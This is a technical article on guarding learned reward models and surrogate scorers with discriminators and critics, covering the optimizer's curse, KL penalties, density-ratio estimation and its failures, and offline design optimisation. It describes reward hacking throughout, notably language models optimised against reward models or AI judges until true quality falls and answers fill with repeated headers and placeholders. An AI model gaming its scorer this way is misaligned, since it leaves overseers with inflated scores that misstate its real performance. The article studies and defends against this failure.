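# Discriminators as guards for learned reward and evaluation models

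## Why a learned scorer fails on unfamiliar outputs

A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell a generating system's outputs from real reference examples. It can guard a learned measure of quality by making the system rely less on the scores of outputs that look unlike those examples. Checking whether an answer helps its reader, or whether a molecule blocks a protein, is usually too expensive to do for every output, so engineers collect a limited set of labelled examples and train a scorer to predict the true score. A generator, which may be a language model, a control policy or a search procedure, then looks for outputs with high predicted scores. This search tends to lead away from the labelled examples, where the scorer is accurate, to outputs where it is less accurate.

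### How engineers train a scorer

The best-known scorers are the reward models of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models to give answers that people prefer. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model is itself a language model, with an extra output that returns a single number r for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts it until the numbers account for the recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry formula, which in its simplest form is

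P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of their comparisons. Training uses only the differences between scores, and only for pairs that annotators compared. The learned score r is therefore an extrapolation for any kind of answer that no annotator saw.

Chemists train scorers, which they often call surrogates, on measurements instead of preferences. Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, fitted a neural network to the measured potency of 800 molecules against EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs target. They then let a molecule generator optimise the network's predictions, which climbed steeply. They checked these predictions against those of a second network of the same kind, trained on 36,220 molecules,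 which did not show the same climb. By this comparison, the first network overestimated potency by about 0.9 units on average, on a logarithmic scale where one unit is a tenfold change, and the gap widened during the run. The 0.9 is an estimate because the second network, though a better model, also predicts potency rather than measuring it.

### Why the highest score is usually an error

Suppose a search has 100 candidates, all with a true score of zero. Ninety resemble the scorer's training data, and the scorer's errors on them average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The other ten are unfamiliar, and the errors on them also average zero but have a standard deviation of 3. The highest-scoring candidate is one of the unfamiliar ten about 89% of the time, and its score averages about 4.7, all of it error. If the search covers 1,000 candidates in the same proportions, the highest-scoring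 candidate is almost always unfamiliar and its score averages about 7.5. The bias towards unfamiliar candidates comes from picking the maximum, since the scorer's errors average zero on both groups.

Decision theorists call the general effect the optimizer's curse, a name coined by Smith and Winkler in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their example, retold in a forum entry titled *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero and are estimated with an error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the rule for N options of equal true value: the winner's average overestimate is the standard deviation of the error times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. That maximum grows slowly, from about 1.5 for ten draws to 2.5 for a hundred, while the overestimate grows in proportion to the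 standard deviation. The top score can therefore come from ten candidates with large scoring errors rather than from ninety with small ones.

The example assumes that errors are larger on unfamiliar candidates, and there is good evidence of this for molecules. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 150 combinations of model and task on molecules with property values at the extremes of the data, where examples are sparse. Even the best model's average error on these molecules was three times its error on ordinary test molecules. Pretraining on large collections of molecules cut the ordinary error by 12% to 35% but left the error at the extremes roughly unchanged. Many of the models kept their predictions inside the range they had seen in training, so they underestimated molecules with exceptionally high values. A scorer's errors on unfamiliar molecules therefore need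 not be overestimates, but an optimiser tends to select the overestimated ones because it looks for high scores.

A learned scorer can do well on held-out data and still fail on unfamiliar outputs. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model predicts the outcomes of past treatments with arbitrarily small average error, yet the treatment it ranks highest achieves nothing. This is possible because the held-out test averages error over the whole historical range, while the optimiser picks a single point at the edge of that range.

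Medina and Janet also ran an experiment that seems to contradict this. They built an artificial scorer that added random noise to a computable property of each molecule, with more noise the further the molecule lay from a training set. Their generator moved towards molecules near the training set even without a guard. They attribute this to the unstable learning signal in the noisy region, which is plausible because noise drawn afresh for each molecule leaves nothing consistent to exploit. A fitted network, however, gives the same molecule the same inflated score every time, and probably gives similar scores to its neighbours, so a generator can learn to produce them.

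### Overoptimisation in language models

When optimisation raises the scorer's score while the true score stalls or falls, researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. The curves they use to describe it go back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models were trained on those labels, and a language model was optimised against the smaller models. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

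To measure how far optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model π and the starting model π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π.

The KL divergence of π from π₀ is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π comes to favour outputs that π₀ would rarely produce. Sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, known as best-of-n, gives a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n nats (using natural logarithms), or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the gold score follows d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Its formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, still held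 in tests up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues show that if the scorer's output were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of constant size, a higher output would still mean a higher true score on average, though by less than the scorer predicted. Such noise could explain the gap between the two scores, but not why the true score starts to fall. They expect the fall to come mostly from outputs outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model rewards length without limit, even when more length no longer helps. The experiment did not separate this cause from others,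 so this explanation remains a well-argued guess.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on medical questions, using a cheap AI judge to check each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps they tested the model on a separate medical benchmark, and both the training judge and a stronger judge, about twenty times as expensive, graded the answers. The stronger judge's score, which stood in for the true one, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. Over the run, the gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

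The errors were nearly all overestimates. The training judge often credited criteria that the stronger judge rejected, while the reverse happened on at most 3.1% of criteria. Answers from late in the runs consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. The stronger judge can also be wrong. A constant bias could not make one curve fall while the other rises, but a bias that changes with the style of the answers could. The runs are solid evidence of overoptimisation but weaker evidence that unfamiliarity caused it, because the training judge was a general language model reading a checklist. Unlike in the chemistry case, there was no task-specific set of labelled answers for the generator to move away from.

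### The KL penalty

The usual defence is to charge the generator for moving away from where it started. In the form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give, training maximises

average r(x, y) − λ · KL(π‖π₀),

where x is the prompt, y the answer and λ sets the price of departure. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues the penalty acted much like stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no better than without it. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

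How much divergence to allow depends on how much labelled data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true scores of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and about any other answer the data contain no information at all. The average gain over the starting model then cannot exceed

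σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget and p the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The useful budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the data: ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats. Real reward models do generalise from one answer to similar ones, which the simplified model leaves out. Even so, a law of this shape fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variance.

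The KL penalty is an imprecise safeguard. A harmless change of style increases KL divergence, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and increase it only slightly. The penalty also measures distance from the starting model, not from the data that the scorer learned from.

### The discriminator as a guard

A discriminator can check directly whether an output resembles the scorer's data. It is trained to tell the generator's outputs from reference data, the real examples that count as familiar. For a new output it returns a probability, which can be converted into a density ratio (how many times more likely the output is under one distribution than under the other). The guard is the rule that uses this result to limit trust in the score. It may flag the output for a person to review, subtract a penalty from the score or scale the score down. This approach is attractive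 because recognising an unfamiliar output should be easier than grading it. The discriminator also needs only samples, while computing the KL divergence requires the probabilities that both models assign.

Two assumptions carry the whole scheme. The discriminator has to detect departure from the reference data, and departure has to go with scoring error.

A discriminator may also fail on unfamiliar outputs, because it is a learned model too and the search may produce outputs unlike those it was trained on. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a wing-design benchmark, shows how this can happen with a related kind of classifier. It gave optimisers a learned surrogate for a computationally intensive airflow simulation. The surrogate had learned only from simulations that ran to completion, and it often predicted strong performance for wings in regions where the simulation was unreliable.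 Of 6,629 requests for a simulation, 4,009 returned no score. Classifiers trained to predict such failures reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.71 on the original data. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case as more suspect than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing. On the wings that optimisers proposed, AUC ranged from 0.41 to 0.75, depending on the task and the model. A discriminator has one advantage over these classifiers because its training set includes the generator's own outputs, but only while those outputs are recent.

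Scorers make larger errors, on average, on outputs unlike their training data, as the threefold error in BOOM suggests. But Antoniuk and colleagues found that for some properties, including density and heat capacity, some models did about as well on molecules with extreme values as on ordinary ones. The guard will misjudge any unfamiliar output with an accurate score and any familiar output with a wrong one.

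### Which data should count as familiar

The reference data for judging where a scorer is reliable should be the examples on which it was trained. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, illustrate this with three predictors, for activity against EGFR, metabolic stability and membrane permeability. Each predictor had its own training set, and so its own region of reliability. They therefore compared every proposed molecule with each training set separately and set the reward to zero unless the molecule was similar enough to all three. They used a similarity score between 0 and 1, with no discriminator, and the thresholds were 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43. Without the rule, predicted properties rose while the molecules moved far from the training data. Pooling the three sets would have hidden the problem,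 since a molecule close to the permeability data may be very different from the activity predictor's training data.

A reward model's training data include answers that people rejected, so it may score ordinary bad answers accurately. A discriminator whose reference data contain only good answers will flag those bad answers. It may also pass polished answers of a kind that the reward model was not trained on.

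Many systems use human-written answers, expert demonstrations, or samples from the starting model instead of the labelled set, sometimes because that set is too small to train a discriminator on, and sometimes because the designers want the generator to imitate good examples as well as avoid bad scores. The generator that Medina and Janet used already had an anchor of this kind. Its objective included each molecule's probability under a starting model trained on a broad chemical database, which keeps the proposals chemically plausible. However, a plausible molecule can still differ greatly from the 800 used to train the activity predictor, and the anchor did not prevent the overestimate of 0.9 units.

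## What a discriminator measures and when its estimate breaks down

Once engineers have chosen the reference data, they train the discriminator like any other two-class classifier. Under ideal conditions, including unlimited data from both sources, its output is an exact function of the density ratio between the reference data and the generator's outputs. Most problems in practice arise because the data is limited.

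### The best possible discriminator

Let p(x) be the probability density of the reference data at x, and q(x) the density of the generator's outputs. Take equally many examples from each source, and let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x came from the reference data. Training usually minimises the logistic loss, which charges −log D(x) for each reference example and −log(1 − D(x)) for each generated one. With unlimited data the two average charges add up to

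L(D) = −∫ [p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx.

A flexible enough discriminator can take any value at one x without affecting its value at another, so the loss can be minimised one x at a time. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is a minimum because both charges are convex in D. Dividing D* by 1 − D* and taking logarithms gives the form that guards use:

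log [D*(x) / (1 − D*(x))] = log p(x) − log q(x).

The log-odds of the best discriminator equal the log density ratio. An output with D = 0.5 is equally likely under the reference distribution and the generator. An output with D = 0.01 is 99 times as likely under the generator as under the reference distribution, a log-ratio of about −4.6. In practice the network computes the log-odds directly, as an unbounded number h(x). *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) points out that the best h is the difference between two log densities, neither of which has to be specified.

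Reference examples are usually scarcer than generated ones, so the formula needs a correction. With N₁ reference examples and N₀ generated ones, the best log-odds are log(p/q) + log(N₁/N₀), and the second term must be subtracted. With 1,000 reference examples and 10,000 generated ones, for example, an output that both sources produce equally often gets D = 0.09, which looks like strong evidence of drift. Adding log 10, about 2.3, brings its log-odds back to zero. Gutmann and colleagues build the correction into the loss by putting the ratio of the two sample sizes inside its logarithms, so the best h is the log density ratio. The correction is exact only for the ideal discriminator. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, cite simulations in which ratios from binary classifiers were severely biased when the sample sizes were unequal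 or the distributions overlapped poorly.

The lowest achievable loss is 2 log 2, about 1.39, minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much p and q differ (here the sum of the KL divergences of p and of q from their even mixture). This loss is 1.39 when the two distributions coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. Because it cannot go below 0, it barely changes as distributions that are already far apart move further apart.

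Two older methods use the same kind of classifier. In 2010 Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a classifier to separate data from artificial noise of known density, then multiplies the estimated density ratio by the noise density to recover the density of the data. Generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, repeatedly update a generator to bring the classifier's accuracy back towards chance. A guard uses the classifier only to find where a scorer's output deserves less trust.

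Even a perfect discriminator can miss outputs that are unfamiliar to the scorer, because it depends on the ratio of an output's density under the reference data to its density under the generator, while familiarity depends only on the first. An output that is extremely rare under both can have a ratio near 1, and so D near 0.5, although the scorer has seen nothing like it. Ordinary sampling seldom produces such outputs, but a search that keeps the best of thousands of samples may well find them.

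### Testing a batch and judging one output

Engineers can use the same classifier to check whether a generator's outputs as a whole have drifted from the reference data or whether one particular output is unfamiliar, but it provides different evidence in each case.

The batch test is the older and safer use. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the procedure: label the two samples 0 and 1, shuffle them and split off a test set, train a classifier on the rest, and compare its accuracy on the test set with chance. If the two sources are identical, no classifier can do better than 50% on average. With 1,000 test examples, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so a result of 53% or more is fairly good evidence of drift. Any real advantage over chance on held-out data shows that the sources differ, so the classifier doesn't need to be well calibrated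 or even very good.

A discriminator's accuracy also puts a lower bound on how much two distributions differ. Their total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), which compares the traffic scenarios that self-driving cars met in road tests, uses the fact that this distance is twice the amount by which the best possible accuracy exceeds one half. A particular discriminator may miss differences, so its accuracy gives only a minimum distance. If its true accuracy is 75%, the distance is at least 0.5.

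The number of outputs the test needs depends on the size of the drift. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), a detector that does not use a discriminator picked up large shifts better than chance with only 20 samples, but it needed orders of magnitude more for medium and small shifts. One of the shifts it detected did not harm the monitored model, so a positive result is a reason to investigate rather than stop. A discriminator helps with the investigation because the examples it ranks as most anomalous show what has changed.

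For a generator under optimisation, a yes-or-no test of whether its outputs differ from the data soon stops being useful. Xu and colleagues argue that every generative model of complex data is wrong somewhere, so the test will always find a difference with enough samples. They argue that it is more useful to ask where the difference lies. Locating it requires the estimated ratio at each output.

Batch and single-output results can disagree in either direction. A batch can show clear drift even when no individual output is unusual enough to flag. Suppose the reference data and the generator's outputs follow bell curves with means of 0.1 and −0.1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible accuracy is 54%, which is easily distinguished from chance with 10,000 test examples. Yet the log-ratio at x is only 0.2x, so hardly any single output is even twice as likely under one curve as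 under the other.

Suppose that 99% of the generator's outputs are indistinguishable from the reference data and 1% are nothing like it. The best accuracy a discriminator can achieve is 50.5%, which a test on 1,000 examples will usually fail to distinguish from chance, even though a good discriminator would easily flag each of the strange outputs. This case should worry anyone who optimises against a scorer, because if the scorer overrates the strange 1%, a best-of-n search will select almost exclusively from it.

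Judging single outputs therefore gives more information, but it requires the discriminator's values to be right at each x, including where it had few training examples.

### Two bell curves

Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, show how this can go wrong with an example simple enough to work by hand. Let the reference data follow a bell curve with mean m and the generator's outputs one with mean −m, both with variance 1. The log-ratio is

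log p(x) − log q(x) = [(x + m)² − (x − m)²] / 2 = 2mx,

a straight line through zero with slope 2m. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over reference examples, whose mean is m, so it equals 2m². The natural discriminator is logistic regression, which fits h(x) = w₀ + w₁x. It has exactly the right form here, with the correct answer at w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 2m, so any failure must come from the limited data.

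At m = 1, the KL divergence is 2 nats and the curves overlap well. About 16% of each sample falls on the wrong side of zero, so the best accuracy is 84%. The fit depends on these misplaced examples, because how quickly they thin out away from zero determines how steep the line should be. With 1,000 examples from each curve, the fitted slope has a standard error of about 0.09 around the true value of 2.

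At m = 5, the KL divergence is 50 nats, and an example lands on the wrong side of zero with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. With 10,000 examples from each curve, the chance that any of the 20,000 is misplaced is about 0.6%. If none is misplaced, a steeper line always lowers the loss, so the fitted slope grows without limit, even though the true slope is 10. Choi and colleagues show that the number of examples needed to avoid this grows exponentially with m². At m = 5, one would need about 1.7 million examples from each curve to expect a single misplaced example.

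In practice the slope stays finite because training stops, and it may stop long before the slope reaches the right value. With a slope of 2, a fifth of the right value, the average loss at m = 5 is already about 0.0003 per example, against 0.69 for guessing, so further training can barely reduce it. A typical reference example would then get a log-ratio of 10 instead of the correct 50. Longer training or weaker regularisation would give a different number. The fitted discriminator separates the two curves perfectly, but the size of its log-odds depends more on the training schedule than on the data.

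Other estimators break down at other distances. A well-known alternative fits the ratio by minimising a KL divergence, without a classifier. *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators* (2025) shows that, when the log-ratio is linear in chosen features, the loss has no minimum if the average feature value of one sample lies outside the region that the other sample spans. For the bell curves, with x as the only feature, this already happens often at m = 2. With 10,000 examples from each curve, the largest generated value is below the reference average in nearly three out of four runs, and no estimate exists for those runs. At that distance, logistic regression still has more than 200 misplaced examples from each curve to work with. The classifier is the more robust method here, which may be one reason for its popularity.

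### The density chasm

When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can tell them apart with almost perfect accuracy and still estimate their density ratio poorly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) named this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments, estimates were usually good when the KL divergence was below about 20 nats and often badly wrong above that. To rule out other causes, they tested a one-dimensional problem with a single parameter to fit, a correctly specified model and an exhaustive search over parameter values. The estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples. Across the sample sizes they tried, multiplying the number of samples by a constant factor reduced the error by only a constant amount.

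The 20-nat figure is best treated as a rule of thumb. In the one-dimensional problem, the KL divergence between a bell curve with a standard deviation of one millionth and one with a standard deviation of 1 is only about 13 nats. For the equal-width curves above, 20 nats corresponds to m ≈ 3.2, where about 8 examples in 10,000 are misplaced. That may be just enough to fit two parameters. The 800 measured molecules that Medina and Janet used to train their activity predictor would give fewer than one misplaced reference example on average.

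Gutmann and colleagues explain the same problem through the shape of the loss. When two distributions differ greatly, many different decision boundaries classify the examples about equally well, so the loss is nearly flat around its minimum and small variations in the sample move the minimum a long way. *Bounds on Lp errors in density ratio estimation via f-divergence loss functions* (2024) derives a lower bound on the error of a large family of ratio estimators. For error measures that penalise large errors more than proportionally, the bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the KL divergence. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) still gives the density chasm as the common explanation for poor estimates.

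Generators easily reach such distances because KL divergence adds up over tokens. A language model whose token choices diverge from the reference by an average of 0.1 nats per token is 30 nats away over a 300-token answer. Rhodes and colleagues note that high-dimensional distributions can easily be hundreds of nats apart.

Whether the chasm matters depends on how the guard uses the estimated log-ratio. A guard that only blocks outputs with a log-ratio below −3 works the same whether the true value is −10 or −50. If the guard instead subtracts a penalty proportional to the log-ratio, the size of the penalty is arbitrary. If it multiplies the score by D, nearly every output scores close to zero, and the scores no longer distinguish the generator's less strange outputs from the rest. A critic avoids this saturation because its score has a limited slope and no ceiling. A less visible problem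 arises when many features separate the two samples perfectly. The loss then does not favour the features that affect the scorer's accuracy, so the discriminator may rely on an irrelevant one, such as formatting.

### Chains of intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues' own remedy replaces one easy classification problem with several harder ones. They create intermediate samples that change gradually from reference-like to generator-like, train one classifier for each neighbouring pair, and add up the estimated log-ratios. The intermediate densities cancel:

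log p₀/pₖ = log p₀/p₁ + log p₁/p₂ + … + log pₖ₋₁/pₖ.

For the bell curves at m = 5, one could place intermediate curves at 3, 1, −1 and −3. Each of the five neighbouring pairs is then as far apart as the curves at m = 1, where 1,000 examples gave a good fit. A classifier trained on each pair has a slope near 2, and the five slopes add up to about 10, the correct value.

Rhodes and colleagues made their intermediate samples by blending pairs of real ones. They used weighted sums or, for discrete data, took some components from one sample and the rest from the other. In their one-dimensional problem, the chain did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. In a test with 320-dimensional Gaussians, the chain accurately estimated a divergence of 80 nats, while a single classifier was badly off above 20 nats.

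In the same small example, the last classifier in the chain learned from data around −3 and −5, but a guard has to evaluate it at every output, including a reference-like one at 5, which is eight standard deviations from the nearest centre of its training data. The extrapolation does no harm here because the true and fitted log-ratios are both straight lines. With a neural network, accurate extrapolation is not guaranteed. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch between training and evaluation data and found it harmless in their experiments, perhaps because their classifiers shared most of their parameters. But *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that on well-separated bell curves, each classifier in the chain was accurate on its own training data and inaccurate on samples from the two ends, and the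 errors carried over into the sum.

*Classification Diffusion Models* (Yadin, Elata and Michaeli, 2024) reports that chains could model handwritten digits but failed on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, partly because small errors in the links accumulate. The paper instead trains a single classifier to predict how much noise has been added to an image. With the usual classification loss, the classifier's probabilities were accurate only for noise levels close to the correct one, even when the loss was low. Adding a second loss, which trained the classifier's gradient to remove noise, corrected the remaining probabilities. This method depends on adding continuous noise, so it does not apply directly to text.

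More recent methods let the number of links go to infinity. The log-ratio at x then becomes the integral of the rate at which the log density at x changes along a path from one distribution to the other. A network learns this rate, called the time score. Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, made the learning faster by fixing an endpoint of the path, so that the rate has an exact formula. A training step on handwritten digits took 58 milliseconds instead of 347, with comparable accuracy. They also prove an error bound that shrinks as the numbers of samples and integration steps grow. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) and *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) remove the numerical integration at evaluation time, the latter with a single-step approximation.

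These advances mostly improve speed, and the older objection still applies to them. The network has to be accurate at the same x along the whole path, including stretches where the training data rarely came near x. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* raises this objection to methods with intermediate distributions in general. As a partial workaround, it suggests trying to estimate the average log-ratio over a set of outputs directly when only that average is needed, which is a simpler task than learning the ratio everywhere. This might work for monitoring overall drift, but it would not help judge a single output.

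### Features, extra classes and bounded ratios

Choi and colleagues tried to bring the two distributions closer. They train an invertible network on the pooled data so that its outputs follow a standard bell curve, and then train the discriminator on those outputs. Because the map is invertible, it changes both densities at x by the same factor, so their ratio is unchanged. In a two-dimensional example with centres at (0, 0) and (3, 3), the estimates improved visibly. Srivastava and colleagues object that an invertible map also preserves the divergence between the distributions, so it can't reduce the gap. Both can be right, because new coordinates may make a moderate gap easier for a network to fit, and the gap in Choi and colleagues' example is only 9 nats.

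Engineers discard information whenever they train a discriminator on embeddings, the numerical summaries that a pretrained model computes, instead of on raw text or molecules. This can bring the distributions being compared closer together. The discriminator then estimates the density ratio of the embeddings, so it cannot detect any difference that the embeddings leave out, even if the scorer responds to that difference.

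Srivastava and colleagues proposed to add classes instead. Their classifier sorts examples into reference data, generated outputs and one or more auxiliary samples that overlap with both. The log-ratio is the difference between the first two class scores. Auxiliary examples fill the empty region between the distributions, so the classifier has training data there, and it learns all the scores together on all the data. Srivastava and colleagues compared this with the earlier methods on two pairs of narrow bell curves, with 100,000 samples:

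| Estimator | Estimate when the true KL divergence is 200.3 | Estimate when it is 355.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One binary classifier | 21.7 | 20.2 |
| Chain of classifiers | 136.1 | 208.1 |
| Invertible features | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| Several classes | 203.3 | 360.4 |

The single classifier gave about the same answer for both pairs, although the second gap is nearly twice as wide. The multi-class method came within 2% both times. The test favoured this method because its class scores were quadratic functions, which is the exact form of the log-ratio between two bell curves. But it stayed fairly accurate on distributions with heavier tails, returning 113.5 for a true value of 103.1 in one case. In 40 dimensions it returned 120 for a true value of 100. Srivastava and colleagues give no error bounds, and they say the choice of auxiliary distribution affects the results considerably. A broad distribution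 that covers both bell curves is easy to find, but the right choice for text is much less obvious, since splicing two answers together would probably produce incoherent text that a classifier could easily detect.

Xu and colleagues avoid unbounded ratios by estimating the relative density ratio, 2p/(p + q), which always lies between 0 and 2. This is twice the output of the ideal discriminator, but they fit it with a different loss, which they describe as more robust to unequal samples and poor overlap. When they moved two bell curves eight standard deviations apart, the distance computed from the relative ratio correctly reached its maximum, while the one computed from the ordinary ratio fell well short. Some errors remained in regions with little data, and the results depended on the function in the network's last layer. Log-ratios of −10 and −50 both become relative ratios near zero, so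 the relative ratio reliably shows that an output is unfamiliar but not how unfamiliar it is.

*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (Antipov, Palma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the discriminator with a generative model. The method trains one model that can generate samples under either of two conditions, and tracks the log-ratio along the path by which the model turns noise into data. On the 320-dimensional test that Rhodes and colleagues had used, where the true value is about 82 nats, the best version of the method was off by 1.2 nats on average, compared with 26.7 for a plain classifier. The method was also applied to gene activity in single cells, with datasets of tens of thousands of cells or more.

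*Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) observes that classifiers over intermediate distributions, time scores and shared invertible features all need samples from both distributions being compared. This is a problem for guards because generated outputs are easy to produce, but the reference set may hold only a few hundred examples. None of these methods adds information about regions with no reference data. They improve the estimate by assuming that the density ratio changes smoothly across such regions, which is reasonable for bell curves but hard to verify for answers or molecules.

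### Checks before relying on a discriminator

Engineers should measure a discriminator's accuracy on held-out reference examples and generated outputs, since a large network can memorise a small reference set. Accuracy near 50% means that the discriminator has found no usable difference. Accuracy of 100% is also a warning, because it means that the samples are separable, as at m = 5, and that the sizes of the log-ratios are probably arbitrary.

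Calibration is a stricter test: about 80% of the held-out examples with D near 0.8 should come from the reference data, assuming equal numbers of each kind. One can check this by sorting the examples into bins by D and counting the reference examples in each bin. If the discriminator is overconfident, a common fix is to replace h with a·h + b and fit a and b on further held-out data. If those data are also separable, a grows without limit during fitting, as the slope did.

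Held-out data can confirm log-ratios only up to a magnitude of roughly the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is about 9 for 10,000 examples and under 7 for 800. Suppose the generator is 160,000 times more likely than the reference data to produce outputs of a certain kind, a log-ratio of −12. A held-out set with 10,000 examples from each source will almost certainly contain no reference example of that kind, so the counts cannot distinguish −12 from −50. A cautious guard would cap the magnitude of its log-ratios near the limit set by the sample size and treat everything beyond it as simply unfamiliar.

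Another check is whether the estimated ratio averages 1 over the generator's outputs, as the true ratio p/q does. For the bell curves at m = 1, an average over 10,000 outputs has a standard error of about 0.07, so a result of 1.5 would reveal a bad fit. At m = 5, even the exact ratio typically averages around a billionth, because the outputs that contribute most to the true average never appear in the sample. A value near zero is therefore a sign of a chasm, but it can't be used to determine whether the fit is bad. Correcting a ratio that fails this test is difficult. When Yu and colleagues tried to estimate the missing constant for an image model with a standard sampling method, their estimates of its logarithm ranged from −1100 to 650 depending on the step size.

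Histograms make several of these problems easy to see. Xu and colleagues plot the estimated ratio separately for real and generated examples, and the log-ratio h can be plotted the same way. At m = 1, the two histograms are broad humps centred on 2 and −2 that overlap heavily. At m = 5, the correct histograms are centred on 50 and −50 and do not overlap. A small separate bump at the low end of the generated histogram points to a minority of strange outputs that the batch test could miss. Where the histograms overlap, their heights also provide a check on calibration, because at any value h the reference histogram should be e^h times as tall as the generated one, or about 7.4 times at h = 2.

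For language models, engineers can also check this method against exact log-ratios, which they can compute because the starting model and the optimised model both assign a probability to any answer. They can train the same kind of discriminator to tell the two models' outputs apart, using as many examples as the real reference set holds, and compare its estimates with the exact values for each answer. The point at which the estimates flatten out as the exact values grow gives an idea of how far engineers can trust the guard's own log-ratios.

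## Keeping a design search near the labelled data

Offline model-based optimisation searches for a better design, such as a molecule, a DNA sequence or a drug dose, using only a fixed set of designs whose true scores are known. It suits a discriminator-based guard well because the labelled designs that trained the scorer can also serve as the reference data. Since 2024, one line of work has used a critic as the guard instead of a classifier, because a critic's score keeps changing as the search moves away from the data.

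### Optimising against a fixed dataset

Engineers first fit a surrogate f by minimising its average squared error on the labelled designs. They then search for the design with the highest predicted score. Each call to the surrogate takes little computation, so the search can make thousands of them, but the engineers take no new measurements until it ends. They then test a few of the proposed designs, perhaps only one.

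*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and Yuan, 2025) reviews the field and calls the exploitation of a surrogate's errors "objective hacking", another name for reward hacking. It divides the methods into those that make the surrogate more accurate away from the data and those that train a generative model to produce good designs. A critic can be added without retraining the surrogate, because the critic changes only the quantity that the search maximises.

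Molecules and DNA sequences are discrete, so an optimiser can't follow a gradient from one to the next. The usual solution is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that turn each design into a list of numbers and back. The surrogate, the critic and the search then work on the encoded design, z.

### The Wasserstein distance and the critic

The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) measures how far the reference distribution P would have to move to become the generator's distribution Q. Each way of pairing the designs from P with the designs from Q gives an average distance between partners, and W(P, Q) is the smallest of these averages.

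For the earlier pair of bell curves, with means m and −m, the best pairing shifts every point by 2m. The distance therefore keeps growing in proportion to the gap between the means, from 2 at m = 1 to 10 at m = 5.

Finding the best pairing directly is slow, since the time can grow with the cube of the number of designs. A theorem that Kantorovich and Rubinstein published in 1958 gives an equivalent definition:

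W(P, Q) = the maximum, over functions c with slope at most 1, of [average of c over P − average of c over Q].

The critic is a network trained to approximate the best c, which gives high values to designs typical of the reference data and low values to designs typical of the generator. Without the slope limit, training could raise the difference indefinitely by scaling c up. For the two bell curves, the best critic is c(x) = x. Its slope equals the limit, so training doesn't have to estimate the slope from the few misplaced examples that logistic regression depends on.

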